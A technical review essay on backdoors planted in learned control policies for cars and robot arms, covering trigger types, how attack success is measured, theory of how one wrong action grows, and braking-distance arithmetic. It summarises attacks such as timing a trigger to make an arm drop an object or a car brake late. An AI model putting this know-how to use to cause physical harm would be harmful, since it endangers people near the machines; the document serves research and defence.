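# Closed-loop consequences of a single triggered action in backdoored physical control

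## Backdoored controllers and the feedback loop

A control policy, or policy, is the learned function that maps a machine's observations to its actions. A self-driving car's policy may take in camera images and laser-scanner readings and output a steering angle and a throttle setting. Many robot arms now run on vision-language-action models (VLAs), policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical command for such an arm as seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper.

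A policy runs in a loop: it receives an observation and issues an action, the machine moves, and the next observation reflects that movement. A control step is one cycle in which a command goes to the motors, and it lasts about 2 to 100 milliseconds. The driving simulations in *AD²* (2026), a study of attacks on self-driving software, run at 20 steps a second, or 50 milliseconds each. Control is closed-loop when each action changes what the policy observes next and new observations can correct earlier errors. It is open-loop when the machine executes commands without using new observations, as a driver does while looking down at the radio.

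A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone puts into a model during training and that appears only when the model observes a trigger. The trigger can be a pattern, an object, a phrase or a manoeuvre, and the action that the policy issues because of it is the triggered action. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology from the US standards institute NIST, add a practical condition: the trigger has to be rare in normal operation, or the model would misbehave in ordinary use and its users would notice. For control policies, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, write the idea as a pair of approximate equalities. Let $x$ be an ordinary observation and $x'$ the same observation with the trigger in it. Then

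$$\pi_{\text{backdoored}}(\cdot\mid x)\approx\pi_{\text{clean}}(\cdot\mid x),\qquad \pi_{\text{backdoored}}(\cdot\mid x')\approx\pi_{\text{target}}(\cdot\mid x'),$$

where $\pi(\cdot\mid x)$ is the probability the policy gives to each possible action and $\pi_{\text{target}}$ is the behaviour the attacker wants. Researchers usually check the left-hand condition on runs that contain no trigger at all. A good score there leaves open how the policy behaves from the odd position in which a triggered action has just left the machine.

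Yu and colleagues also divide triggers into instant and sequential ones. An instant trigger is complete in one observation. *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019), for example, uses a 3-by-3-pixel patch in the corner of Atari game screens. A sequential trigger unfolds over several observations. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving attack in which two cars overtake the victim at the same time, and the victim then swings left. No single frame contains that trigger, so its onset is the moment the pattern is complete.

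Attackers first built backdoors for image classifiers, where a small white square in a photograph might make the model return whatever label the attacker chose. The damage from one error is easy to bound in this setting because misreading one photograph does not change the next, so a tester can count the errors. Guo and Huang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, call such triggers stateless. If a backdoored driving policy brakes on a clear road, however, the car is slower at the next step, the gap to the vehicle behind is shorter, and the camera sees the scene from further back than it otherwise would have. The policy makes its next decision from that state, in which gentle braking, safe a moment ago, may no longer be safe.

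*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) studies false data sent between cars that share their sensor readings. It first tests the attacks on recorded drives, in which the victim cannot react, then repeats them in a simulator where the car perceives, plans and moves at every frame. In the simulator, the false data made the car brake without cause on 9 of 12 roads and lose 11.7 km/h on average within a second. In a different scenario, the data made a stopped vehicle appear to be clear of the lane. The car braked late in 4 of 10 cases, and the time to collision fell from 2.6 seconds to below 1.5. In the worst case, the car was still moving at 22 km/h with 0.1 seconds left before impact.

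State deviation is the difference between the state a machine reaches after a wrong action and the state it would otherwise have reached. A critical state is one in which the choice of action strongly affects the final outcome. An unrecoverable state is one from which no available action can avoid the failure. For example, a car travelling at 22 km/h covers about 60 centimetres in a tenth of a second. If it is that far from a collision, stopping in time would take a deceleration of some 30 m/s², several times what ordinary tyres can deliver, so the state is unrecoverable unless the car has room to swerve. Recovery is a return to safe operation, or to the task, after a disturbance and without outside help.

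### Three meanings of "single"

A "single triggered action" can mean one motor command, one model output or one appearance of the trigger. These can differ in duration by a factor of a hundred or more.

One motor command lasts one control step. Hard braking at 8 m/s² for a 50-millisecond step slows a car by about 1.4 km/h, which a driver behind would hardly notice.

One model output often contains more than one command, because many robot policies produce an action chunk, a sequence of commands that the robot executes before using a new observation. The models in *FlipVLA* (2026) output 8 commands at a time, and the one in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) outputs 50. At 20 commands a second, a chunk of 50 would take two and a half seconds. Xu, Shang and colleagues point out in *SilentDrift* that the robot runs in open loop, without visual feedback, for the length of the chunk,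 so small errors in each command add up. Visual feedback can correct them only when the next chunk begins.

One appearance of the trigger can affect many outputs. A car that sees a trigger for one second at 20 steps a second issues 20 commands, so braking that slowed it by 1.4 km/h in one step would slow it by about 29 km/h. In some experiments the trigger stays until the attack has succeeded. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DropVLA*, switch the trigger on when a simulated arm has lifted an object to a set height and leave it on until the object has fallen back below that height. Li and colleagues put a phrase into the written instruction and an object into the scene, and both can remain there while the robot works.

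If one motor command is enough to cause a crash, a whole chunk of commands or a whole appearance of the trigger would normally be enough too. But most attack experiments test a whole appearance of the trigger, and a crash in such a test doesn't show that one command would have been enough.

### What an attack success rate counts

The attack success rate is the share of triggered trials that meet a study's own criterion, which may be an action, a failed task or a crash.

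*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures attack success by the policy's actions. In its tasks with continuous controls, a triggered state counts as a success if every component of the policy's action is within 0.2 of the target action. The attack reached 92.3% in a simulated crossing, where a small wheeled robot has to avoid another robot and the target action is to accelerate. On real hardware the robot did accelerate into a crash, but the 92.3% is the share of actions that matched the target, whether or not the robot hit anything. The rate in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* is even further removed from physical consequences, because it comes from 100 recorded camera frames and nothing moves in response to the policy's output.

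*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) falls somewhere in between. It counts real-robot trials in which the robot performs the target behaviour after seeing a patch. In the case it illustrates, the robot drives forward into a collision. SleeperNets, an earlier attack, scored 21.3% in these trials, whereas a version of it scored 99.8% in the simulated crossing of Rathbun and colleagues. The task, sensors and criterion all differ, so we can't tell from the two percentages which of them caused the gap.

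Measuring how far the action departs from normal does not solve the problem. *FlipVLA* averages the absolute difference between the modified and original models' outputs over all $8\times7=56$ numbers in a chunk. If the gripper command runs from +1 (closed) to −1 (open), opening the gripper in one of the eight commands changes one number by 2, which gives an average of $2/56\approx0.036$. Shifting every number by 0.036 gives the same average. The first change may drop a glass, while the second may move the hand slightly to one side. This is presumably why *FlipVLA* reports task completion separately.

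Counting failed tasks brings in the physical outcome, but it also brings in failures that have nothing to do with the trigger. For attacks meant to disrupt a task, Li and colleagues define the rate as

$$\text{attack success rate}=1-\text{task success rate}.$$

They warn that the model might have failed some of these tasks even without the trigger, and their results show how large that share can get. On LIBERO-10, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, versions of SpatialVLA carrying their backdoor completed only 14 to 23% of tasks with no trigger present, so an attack with no effect would still score at least 77%. They report a score of 100% for one disruptive attack on the same model and tasks, but the trigger could have made a difference in perhaps a fifth of those failures.

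Tasks can also fail in different ways. *TMT* (2026) shows three backdoors on one simulated task, in which an arm should put two groceries into a basket. Under one the arm wanders off, under another it neatly picks up the wrong object, and under the third the gripper opens partway through. All three count equally as successful attacks if the criterion is a failed task. In *TrapVLA*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object to this criterion and require the robot to fail in the way the attacker specified, for example by grasping at a set offset. Li and colleagues apply a similarly strict standard to their own attack, which has to reproduce a whole sequence of movements. Its average success rate is 58.4%, compared with nearly 100% for attacks that only need to make the task fail, but it is arguably more useful to the attacker.

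Direct measures of safety are less common. *ANNIE* (2025) counts trials in which the robot breaks a safety rule, because a task can fail through inaccuracy alone. *AD²* uses a standard driving score, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction (0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting another vehicle). A car that finishes its route after hitting one vehicle scores 60, the same as a car that gets stuck, unharmed, after 60% of the route, so crashes have to be assessed from the collision data.

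Even within one system, the attack's success rate depends on where researchers measure it. *BadDreamer* (2026) attacks the part of a driving system that predicts how the scene will develop, so that a delivery rider in a yellow helmet vanishes from the prediction. The attack succeeds in 92.5% of cases when measured in the prediction and in 86.2% when measured end to end, which includes the part that chooses the driving action. A rider in blue, who is not the trigger, still produced an end-to-end "success" in 24.6% of cases.

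As early as 2019, Kiourti and colleagues measured the triggered action and its consequence separately. Across six Atari games, their backdoored policies took the target action in 99 to 100% of triggered states. They also counted how many consecutive states needed the trigger before the player lost a life. In Breakout, where a paddle has to keep a ball in play, this still took an average of 20 to 26 states, depending on the attack, even though the policy almost always took the wrong action. A normal policy shown the same trigger lasted an average of 723.

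### Backdoors and run-time perturbations

Much of the evidence about wrong actions comes from attacks that involve no backdoor. In an adversarial perturbation, the attacker leaves the model alone and changes its input at run time. The policy receives $x+\delta$ instead of $x$, where $\delta$ is computed to produce a wrong output and is often small enough for people to overlook. Vassilev and colleagues place such attacks at the deployment stage. A backdoor attack requires control of the training data, to plant the behaviour, and of the later input, to show the trigger, though an attacker can also plant the backdoor by tampering with the model or its code.

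Once a wrong command reaches the motors, its physical effect does not depend on what caused it. A car that brakes late because of false sensor data covers the same distance as one that brakes equally late because of a backdoor. Perturbation experiments are therefore good evidence of what a wrong action does, but not of how reliably a trigger produces one. That reliability can be fragile. In the *DropVLA* simulations, moving the visual trigger from the corner of the image to the centre cut the success rate of one backdoored policy from 99.5% to 0.5%.

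Run-time attackers can also adapt during an attack. *BadWAM* (2026), an attack on robot models that predict future images along with actions, recomputes its perturbation each time the robot replans. Its results therefore describe a sustained series of wrong outputs rather than a single wrong command. They also come only from simulation, because the effects of the wrong commands on a real robot could not be bounded in advance.

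Backdoor experiments also differ from perturbation experiments after the attack stops, because the system must recover under the altered network rather than an unmodified policy. If the policy has a memory, the trigger may still influence it after leaving view.

### Two opposed expectations

On one view, a single triggered action can cause serious harm because physical damage is permanent. A dropped glass stays broken even if the policy behaves perfectly from the next step on. Xu and colleagues argue in *DropVLA* that a brief deviation at a critical moment can have serious physical consequences, citing the release of a held object as an irreversible change. Yu and colleagues expect sequential decisions to amplify small shifts in behaviour into catastrophes.

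One view is that a single triggered step is usually harmless because feedback corrects it. A car that loses 1.4 km/h speeds up again, and a robot hand that moves a centimetre too far moves back. *BadWAM* tests in closed loop because small shifts in action may build up and cause a failure only after several rounds of planning, which gives this view some support.

The Breakout result fits either view. Kiourti and colleagues note that about 20 states is roughly the interval between two contacts of ball and paddle. A misplaced paddle loses the life only if it is still out of place when the ball comes down. The experiment cannot show whether one wrong action just before contact would have been enough, or whether it took many wrong actions to move the paddle too far away.

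If a trigger appears at random, the risk from one triggered step depends on what share of its time the machine spends in critical states. An attacker who controls the timing needs only one such state in the whole task. The *DropVLA* experiments give the attacker this control, since the trigger appears just when the arm has lifted the object.

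## Theory of how one wrong action alters the states that follow

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains policies to maximise a score, has an exact expression for the cost of one wrong action. Each run of a machine gets a return, a number that totals how well the run went. For an arm carrying a glass, the return might be 1 if the glass arrives intact and 0 if it doesn't. Let $\pi$ be the backdoored policy as it behaves with no trigger in view, and let $a'$ be the triggered action. $V(s)$ is the expected return when the machine starts in state $s$ and $\pi$ chooses every action until the end of the run. $Q(s,a')$ is the expected return when the machine takes $a'$ in state $s$ and $\pi$ chooses every action after that. The cost of the triggered action is

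$$V(s)-Q(s,a').$$

If $\pi$ always picks the same action in a given state, the two terms describe runs that differ in a single action. $Q$ already includes the effects of everything the policy does afterwards, whether that repairs the damage or worsens it. If the task has a time limit, both terms also depend on the time left, since a deviation that takes the policy ten seconds to repair still ruins the run if only five remain.

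Suppose an arm carrying a glass normally succeeds in 95% of runs, and a trigger makes it open its gripper for one step. If the glass is a centimetre above the table, it lands upright, the arm picks it up again and 90% of runs succeed, a drop of 5 percentage points. If the glass is a metre above a stone floor, no run succeeds, a drop of 95 points. The wrong command is the same in both cases, and so is the correct one, which is to keep the gripper closed. Any measure that compares only the two commands, such as the average difference in *FlipVLA*, therefore gives both cases the same score. The drop in success rate is 19 times larger in the second case because it also depends on the state in which the gripper opens.

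Here, a state is critical if $V(s)-Q(s,a')$ is large for some available action $a'$. In an unrecoverable state, another wrong action loses no value because the run fails either way.

The formula extends to a trigger that stays in view. If it produces $k$ wrong actions in a row, the total cost is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_i)-Q(s_i,a'_i)\big],$$

where $s_i$ is the state after $i$ triggered actions and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over runs. To see why, imagine handing control back to $\pi$ after $i$ wrong actions, then after $i+1$, and adding up the differences. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, use the same decomposition to compare a learned policy with its teacher. The terms need not be similar in size. One step may account for nearly the whole cost of a trigger that lasts for 20.

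### How a deviation shrinks or grows

The formula gives the cost but not the mechanism behind it. The simplest model of the mechanism multiplies the state deviation at step $t$, written $e_t$, by a fixed number to get the deviation at the next step:

$$e_{t+1}=\rho\,e_t,\qquad\text{so}\qquad e_t=\rho^t e_0.$$

| $\rho$ | Deviation at the start | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
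| 0.9 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 2.6 | 6.7 |

At 20 steps a second, the last column is one second after the wrong action.

The first row describes a car whose lane-keeping steers it back towards the centre of the lane. It also describes an arm that receives absolute target positions, because the motor controller pulls the hand to the next target from wherever it is. The middle row describes an arm whose commands are changes in position. If one command moves the hand a centimetre too far and the later commands don't change, the hand stays a centimetre off. A box that the arm has pushed aside also stays where it was pushed. The third row describes machines that move away from their balance point, such as a two-wheeled balancing robot or a car at the start of a skid.

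The value of $\rho$ depends on the policy as well as the machine, and feedback can itself cause a deviation to grow. Suppose a machine's deviation would grow by 10% a step without control, and the policy subtracts $k$ times the deviation at each step, so that $\rho=1.1-k$. With $k=0.2$, $\rho$ is $0.9$ and the deviation shrinks. With $k=2.3$, the policy overcorrects. $\rho$ is then $-1.2$, so the deviation changes sign and grows by 20% at each step.

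A single number cannot fully describe how a wrong action affects later states. If a steering error turns a car by one degree at 20 m/s and nothing corrects the heading, the car moves about 35 centimetres sideways in the next second, and this sideways deviation grows linearly rather than exponentially. A deviation that later shrinks can also cause harm if the car hits a nearby barrier first.

*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) measured growth rates of this kind on simulated robot arms, in an experiment similar to a single triggered action. At each of thousands of states across twelve tasks, Goyal altered one command by a random amount, about as large as the trained policy's usual error, and replayed the remaining commands unchanged. The slope of the logarithm of the deviation over the next 24 steps estimates $\ln\rho$. In a task where the arm lifts a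 cube, the median slope was 0.015, which means growth by a factor of about 1.4 over the 24 steps. In a task where the arm assembles a frame and hangs a tool on it, the median was 0.026, or a factor of 1.9.

The fitted slope varied much more within one task than between tasks. In the top 5% of cube-lifting states, it was at least 0.184, which corresponds to an error of the same typical size growing more than eighty-fold. This is good evidence that the state matters more than the size of the error.

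It is also evidence against a constant $\rho$. Goyal classed a state as unstable if the fitted growth at least doubled the deviation within the window and was clearly distinguishable from zero. In the cube-lifting demonstrations, 70% of states met this test over the first 8 steps and 21% did over 24 steps. The deviation typically rises fast and then levels off, so using a $\rho$ estimated from the first few steps would make the table above overstate later growth. None of these states showed clear shrinkage over either window. A persistent deviation is not necessarily a failure, though, since an arm can lift a cube from a slightly different angle. Goyal measured distances between runs rather than task failures.

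### Errors that grow with the square of the horizon

Most robot policies come from imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy an expert's actions, usually those of a person operating the machine. The best-known theory of accumulating errors concerns these policies. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the performance gap between the policy and the expert can grow with the square of the number of steps in the task (the horizon).

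Let the task last $T$ steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the learned policy picks a different action from the expert's, averaged over the states that the expert visits. If $J$ is the expected total cost of a run, then

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi_{\text{expert}})+T^2\epsilon.$$

Until its first mistake, the policy is in states that the expert would also have reached, so the chance of a first mistake is about $\epsilon$ per step. After that mistake, it may receive observations that no demonstration contained, and in the worst case it incurs the maximum cost of 1 at every remaining step, up to $T$ in all. Each step therefore adds at most $\epsilon T$ to the expected extra cost, for a total of at most $\epsilon T^2$. With $T=200$ and $\epsilon=0.001$, the policy would average 0.2 mistakes per run if it stayed in the expert's states, but the bound on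 its extra cost is 40. Some problems do reach this quadratic growth, so a better proof could not remove it in general.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell replace one factor of $T$ with $u$, the most that a single deviation can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. This is the value difference from the start of this section, with costs in place of returns. If $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the states that the learned policy itself reaches, the extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$. When the expert can return to a normal course within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the extra cost grows linearly with $T$, but $u$ can be as large as $T$ when the expert can't recover that quickly.

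This bound assumes that the expert takes over after the wrong action, but in a backdoored machine the learned policy has to recover by itself. An expert driver might easily straighten a skewed car, while the policy might steer it into the verge because its training data included no car at that angle. DAgger, the training method that Ross and colleagues propose, addresses this by asking the expert for the right action in states that the learned policy has reached. The training data then covers states that follow the policy's ordinary mistakes, but if the trigger never appears during those runs, it may still lack the states just after a triggered action.

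### Exponential growth in stable systems

Ross and Bagnell count an action as either right or wrong, which suits a game with a few buttons. In driving, the learner's steering angle never exactly matches the expert's. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) study such continuous actions in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* and reach a more pessimistic result, even though their assumptions seem to favour the learner.

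They assume a machine that is stable by itself. Take two runs from the same starting state that differ in one command, $u_k$ in one and $u'_k$ in the other. Their definition of stability then gives

$$\lVert x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\rVert\le C\rho^{\,t-k}\lVert u_k-u'_k\rVert,\qquad C\ge1,\quad 0<\rho<1,$$

where $x$ is the state. This is the shrinking row of the table, with a constant $C$ that allows some growth at first. The machine is also stable under the expert's control, and the expert's actions vary smoothly with the state. The learner sees demonstrations but doesn't know the machine's dynamics and can't practise. Its policy must be smooth too, must use only the current state, and may add randomness only if the randomness is the same everywhere.

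The theorem concerns a family of problems that all meet these conditions, and on each a learner can copy the expert closely in the demonstrated states. But for any method of choosing a policy of the permitted kind, the family includes at least one problem on which the learner's expected extra cost in operation has a lower bound that grows exponentially with the number of steps, $H$. Up to a ceiling, this bound is a constant times $1.05^H$ times the copying error that a good method achieves. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 130 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200. The expert's own policy is of the permitted kind, so a good policy always exists, but the demonstrations don't contain enough information to find it.

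The core of the proof is a pair of machines that a learner can't tell apart. Each has a state with two numbers, $p$ and $q$, and takes two commands, $u$ and $v$. With one choice of the free parameter in the construction, the machines are

$$\text{A:}\quad p_{\text{next}}=1.4p+0.6q+u,\qquad q_{\text{next}}=-0.6p+0.2q+v,$$

$$\text{B:}\quad p_{\text{next}}=-0.9p+0.6q+u,\qquad q_{\text{next}}=0.2q+v.$$

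With no commands at all, both settle back to zero. In A, $p$ would grow if it were alone, but $q$ pulls it back.

Each machine has its own expert, which brings $p$ to zero in one step. In the relevant demonstrations $p$ starts at zero, so both experts set $u=-0.6q$, which cancels the influence of $q$ on $p$. The learner copies this, but it must also choose some response $u=ap$ to a non-zero $p$, which it has never seen. Each step then multiplies $p$ by $1.4+a$ in machine A and by $-0.9+a$ in machine B. Machine A is stable only if $a$ lies between −2.4 and −0.4, and machine B only if $a$ lies between −0.1 and 1.9, so no value of $a$ stabilizes both. The best compromise, $a=-0.25$, multiplies the size of the deviation by 1.15 at every step, so an error of 1 grows to 16 after 20 steps.

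The full construction adds a second region of states, where the expert's command follows a curve that the learner can only approximate. A small error there moves $p$ away from zero, and the learner's feedback then makes the deviation grow.

Simchowitz and colleagues also ran policies on a machine of this type. As a plain imitation policy trained, its error on held-out demonstrations fell but its error in operation rose. Random commands did worse than the learned policies at first but better in the end, because the machine's natural stability kept the errors from accumulating. This raises a concern for backdoor testing, which relies on good scores in normal runs.

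In both theories, the learner keeps making errors. Ross and Bagnell's learner can make a new mistake at every step, and Simchowitz and colleagues' learner applies the wrong feedback at every step. A trigger that produces one wrong action introduces only one deviation, so neither $T^2\epsilon$ nor $1.05^H$ can be used to estimate its effect. But a learned policy may still be unstable in states its training never covered. On machine A or B, one triggered command that moved $p$ away from zero would start the growth, and no test with $p$ at zero would have revealed the instability.

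The same work contains a reassuring bound for policies that are stable in the states they reach. If the machine under the learned policy satisfies the definition above, with constants $C$ and $\rho$, and the policy's output changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the state, then one wrong action $a'$ costs at most

$$\frac{C(2+L)}{1-\rho}\,\lVert a'-\pi(s)\rVert,$$

provided that the cost at each step also varies gradually with state and action. With $C=1$, $L=1$ and $\rho=0.9$, the factor is 30, so an action error of 0.01 adds at most 0.3 to the total cost of the run. Here the size of the wrong action does limit the damage. But the definition requires the disturbed run to converge on the undisturbed one, and a run with a broken glass never converges on a run with an intact one. The bound covers a hand that strays a little, not a hand that lets go.

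How often real policies are unstable off their normal course has to be measured, because the theorem proves only that bad cases exist. Simchowitz and colleagues show that demonstrations spread widely enough around the normal course rule out exponential growth of the error. But if the machine is unstable without control and the expert's ordinary demonstrations are the only data, there are problems on which the error can double at every step, whatever the learning method.

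### The dispute over action chunks

A policy's response to feedback can enlarge a deviation, so using feedback less often can help. This is one explanation for the success of action chunks, which are sequences of actions that a robot carries out without using new observations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that sufficiently long chunks prevent exponential growth of the deviation if the machine is stable without feedback. The machine's own stability shrinks the deviation during a chunk, but the policy may enlarge it when it responds to a new observation at the end. For example, if the machine removes a tenth of the deviation per step and the policy's response triples what is left, a 10-step chunk reduces the deviation to 0.35 times its starting size and the response then raises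 it to 1.05 times, so it grows from chunk to chunk. With 11-step chunks, the deviation ends at 0.94 times its starting size, so it shrinks. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the policy's sensitivity, so fairly short chunks can be enough.

The robot has to execute the action chunk, not just predict it. Zhang and colleagues argue that robot arms often meet the stability condition because a fast motor controller tracks the commanded positions. They state that chunking is not enough for a machine that is unstable without feedback.

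Goyal's measurements cast doubt on how far the condition holds in practice. Among states with a clear trend, deviations grew during an action chunk more often than they shrank. Replanning from a new observation at every step often stopped the growth, but almost never turned a growing deviation into a clearly shrinking one. Goyal attributes this to training on expert demonstrations alone, which contain few examples of recovery.

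Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, accept that chunks reduce accumulating errors but give a different reason. They assume smooth, deterministic dynamics, in which the errors of a policy that observes the state at every step can grow as $2^H$ over $H$ steps. With chunks of $k$ commands, the bound falls to $(k+1)^{H/k}$. For 100 steps and chunks of 10, it drops from about $10^{30}$ to about $10^{10}$, though numbers this large also show how loose such worst-case bounds are. A delayed policy, which chooses a new action at each step from an observation $k$ steps old, has the same bound. The benefit therefore comes from the older observation, which past errors have had less time to distort.

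Their simulations partly support this. On LIBERO-90, a set of 90 manipulation tasks, a policy that used a new observation at every step succeeded in 68.9% of trials, compared with 89.2% for a policy that executed actions in chunks and 94.0% for a delayed policy. On the tool-hanging task, the every-step policy succeeded in 28.0% of trials, the chunked policy in 75.2% and the delayed policy in 51.6%, so the delay explains only part of the gain there. They attribute the rest to chunked training, which teaches the policy to predict each action from observations of many different ages.

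Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, dispute that accumulating errors are the main reason long action chunks help. Human demonstrators pause and follow plans that the camera can't see. A policy that sees only the last two frames can't tell how long it has been pausing, so it may hover over a table leg, align with it again and again, and never pick it up. A long chunk carries it through the pause. To test this, they trained policies on a scripted expert whose actions depended only on what the policy could see. With 200 or more demonstrations, looking at every step was best or nearly best. Adding hidden pauses and plans to the script made longer chunks useful again. Extra training on corrected failures, which should reduce accumulating errors, changed the best chunk length only slightly.

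They then gave policies a longer memory. On a real robot that had to shake one pill out of a bottle, a policy with two frames of memory succeeded in 50% of trials when it took a new observation after 2 commands and 75% when it took one after 8. With eight frames of memory, the order reversed, with 90% success after 2 commands and 60% after 8. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so the margins of error are wide, but a second task, sliding a paper slip into a small bag, showed the same reversal.

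The amount of data partly explains why Zeng and colleagues disagree with Zhang and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues used 50 or 100 demonstrations and found that longer chunks helped on the tool-hanging task even when the policy could see the full state. Zeng and colleagues also found that chunks helped with their fully visible expert at 100 demonstrations, but not at 200. Both mechanisms are probably real, and accumulating errors probably matter more when demonstrations are scarce.

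These experiments count success in tasks where the policy makes many small errors of its own, so they don't settle how chunks change the effect of a single triggered action. After one large error, a chunk mainly postpones the response. If the wrong command is the first of 50, the other 49 were meant for a state that the robot is no longer in. If the trigger was in view when the policy computed the chunk, all 50 may be wrong, and *SilentDrift* exploits this window. A delayed policy has a similar handicap, because it can't begin to correct the deviation until it receives observations that show it. The postponement does no harm if the machine is stable and has room to spare, and it may even help if the policy would have reacted badly, but it is harmful when the arm is about to close on the wrong spot.

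Restoring feedback within a chunk lets the robot make corrections it would otherwise miss, and this raised success rates in experiments. The policy in *ActionCodec2* (2026) can receive the measured state after every command and adjust the rest of the chunk. In simulated tasks with randomly altered loads, joint damping and friction, it completed 79.0% of trials with this feedback, compared with 64.7% when it saw the state only at the start of each chunk. When objects moved unpredictably, the share of successful grasps rose from 27.6% to 46.2%.

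*SPINDLE* (2026) leaves the policy unchanged and adds a small corrector that compares the arm's predicted and measured positions at every step. With chunks of 50 commands, the corrector raised success by 24 to 32 percentage points when the motors responded too weakly. It would not help against a backdoor, because it makes the arm follow the policy's commands more faithfully, and after a trigger those commands are the attacker's.

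Even an obvious failure can get no response until a chunk ends. *CLAP* (2026) describes a suction arm driven by π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence. The arm executes 25 commands over 0.83 seconds before the policy receives a new observation. If the cup loses its object early in the chunk, the arm completes the movement with nothing attached. *CLAP* adds a vacuum sensor that stops the chunk after four consecutive steps, or 0.13 seconds, in which the cup should be holding something and isn't. The check applies only while the policy is commanding suction, so it would not detect a triggered action that switched the suction off.

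## Calculating the last moment for correction from speed and distance

For a car that approaches a stationary obstacle, school mechanics is enough to locate the critical states. Let $v$ be the car's speed in metres per second and $a$ the deceleration that its brakes produce, in m/s². Braking to a standstill takes $v/a$ seconds at an average speed of $v/2$, so the stopping distance is

$$\frac v2\cdot\frac va=\frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

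With $a=8$, which is hard braking on a dry road, a car at 15 m/s (54 km/h) needs 14.1 m.

Now suppose that a trigger appears just when the car should start to brake. The triggered action accelerates the car at $u$ m/s² for $\Delta$ seconds, and then the policy brakes at $a$. During the error the car covers $v\Delta+u\Delta^2/2$ metres and reaches a speed of $v+u\Delta$. The total distance $D$ that it needs is therefore

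$$D=v\Delta+\frac{u\Delta^2}{2}+\frac{(v+u\Delta)^2}{2a}=\frac{v^2}{2a}+\left(1+\frac ua\right)\left(v\Delta+\frac{u\Delta^2}{2}\right).$$

The last term is the extra distance caused by the error. The 1 in its first bracket accounts for the road covered during the error, and $u/a$ for the longer braking from a higher speed. With $u=3$, the distances are:

| Speed | No error | One wrong step of 0.05 s | Half a second of wrong steps |
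|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 14.1 m | 15.1 m | 24.9 m |
| 30 m/s | 56.3 m | 58.3 m | 77.4 m |

Most of the extra distance comes from the failure to brake. If the triggered action had only held the speed constant ($u=0$) at 15 m/s for half a second, it would still have added 7.5 m of the 10.8 m.

If the gap $d$ is shorter than $D$, and the error ends before the car arrives, the car hits the obstacle at a speed of $\sqrt{2a(D-d)}$. With a gap of 20 m, the half-second error at 15 m/s leads to an impact at about 8.8 m/s. Because of the square root, even a small shortfall leads to a considerable impact speed, and a car that is one metre short of the distance it needs hits at 4 m/s.

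The error affects whether there is a crash only if the gap is between $v^2/(2a)$ and $D$. Braking after the error still prevents a crash if the gap is longer than $D$, and the crash was already unavoidable before the error if the gap is shorter than $v^2/(2a)$. At 15 m/s, this range is 1.0 m wide if the error lasts one step and 10.8 m wide if it lasts half a second. At 30 m/s, the widths are 2.1 m and 21.1 m.

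The time a car takes to cross the band hardly depends on its speed. At constant speed, crossing takes roughly $(1+u/a)\Delta$ seconds, or 0.07 seconds for the one-step error. A one-step trigger appearing at a random moment in a ten-second approach would have about a 0.7% chance of falling within the band.

Early braking narrows the band of distances in which an error causes a collision. A car that brakes at a comfortable 3 m/s² from 37.5 m away stops just short of the obstacle. If the policy can still brake at 8 m/s² after an error, a half-second error causes a collision only if it occurs in the last 9 m, when the car has already slowed to about 7 m/s, and a one-step error only if it occurs in the last 9 cm.

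Engineers often express the margin as time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. Braking alone can avoid a stationary obstacle if this time is at least $v/(2a)$, which is 0.9 seconds at 15 m/s and 1.9 seconds at 30 m/s. A car with 1.5 seconds left can therefore stop in time at 15 m/s but not at 30 m/s, so a single safety threshold for all speeds would be misleading. UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, as reproduced by Lexploria, uses the relative speed to calculate the time to collision at which the car must avoid a slower vehicle cutting in. This duty also applies only if the other vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

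### When the obstacle is moving

In traffic the obstacle is usually another car, which needs some distance to stop as well. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, derive a minimum following distance for this case. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is a set of formal driving rules from Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. The rear car accelerates as hard as it can for a response time and then brakes, while the front car brakes hard from the start. In the notation used here, with $w$ for the front car's speed and $b$ for its hardest braking, the minimum distance is

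$$d_{\min}=\max\left\{D-\frac{w^2}{2b},\;0\right\}.$$

If the front car is stationary, the minimum gap is $D$. If both cars travel at 15 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², their stopping distances cancel, and the minimum gap is 10.8 m for a response time of half a second.

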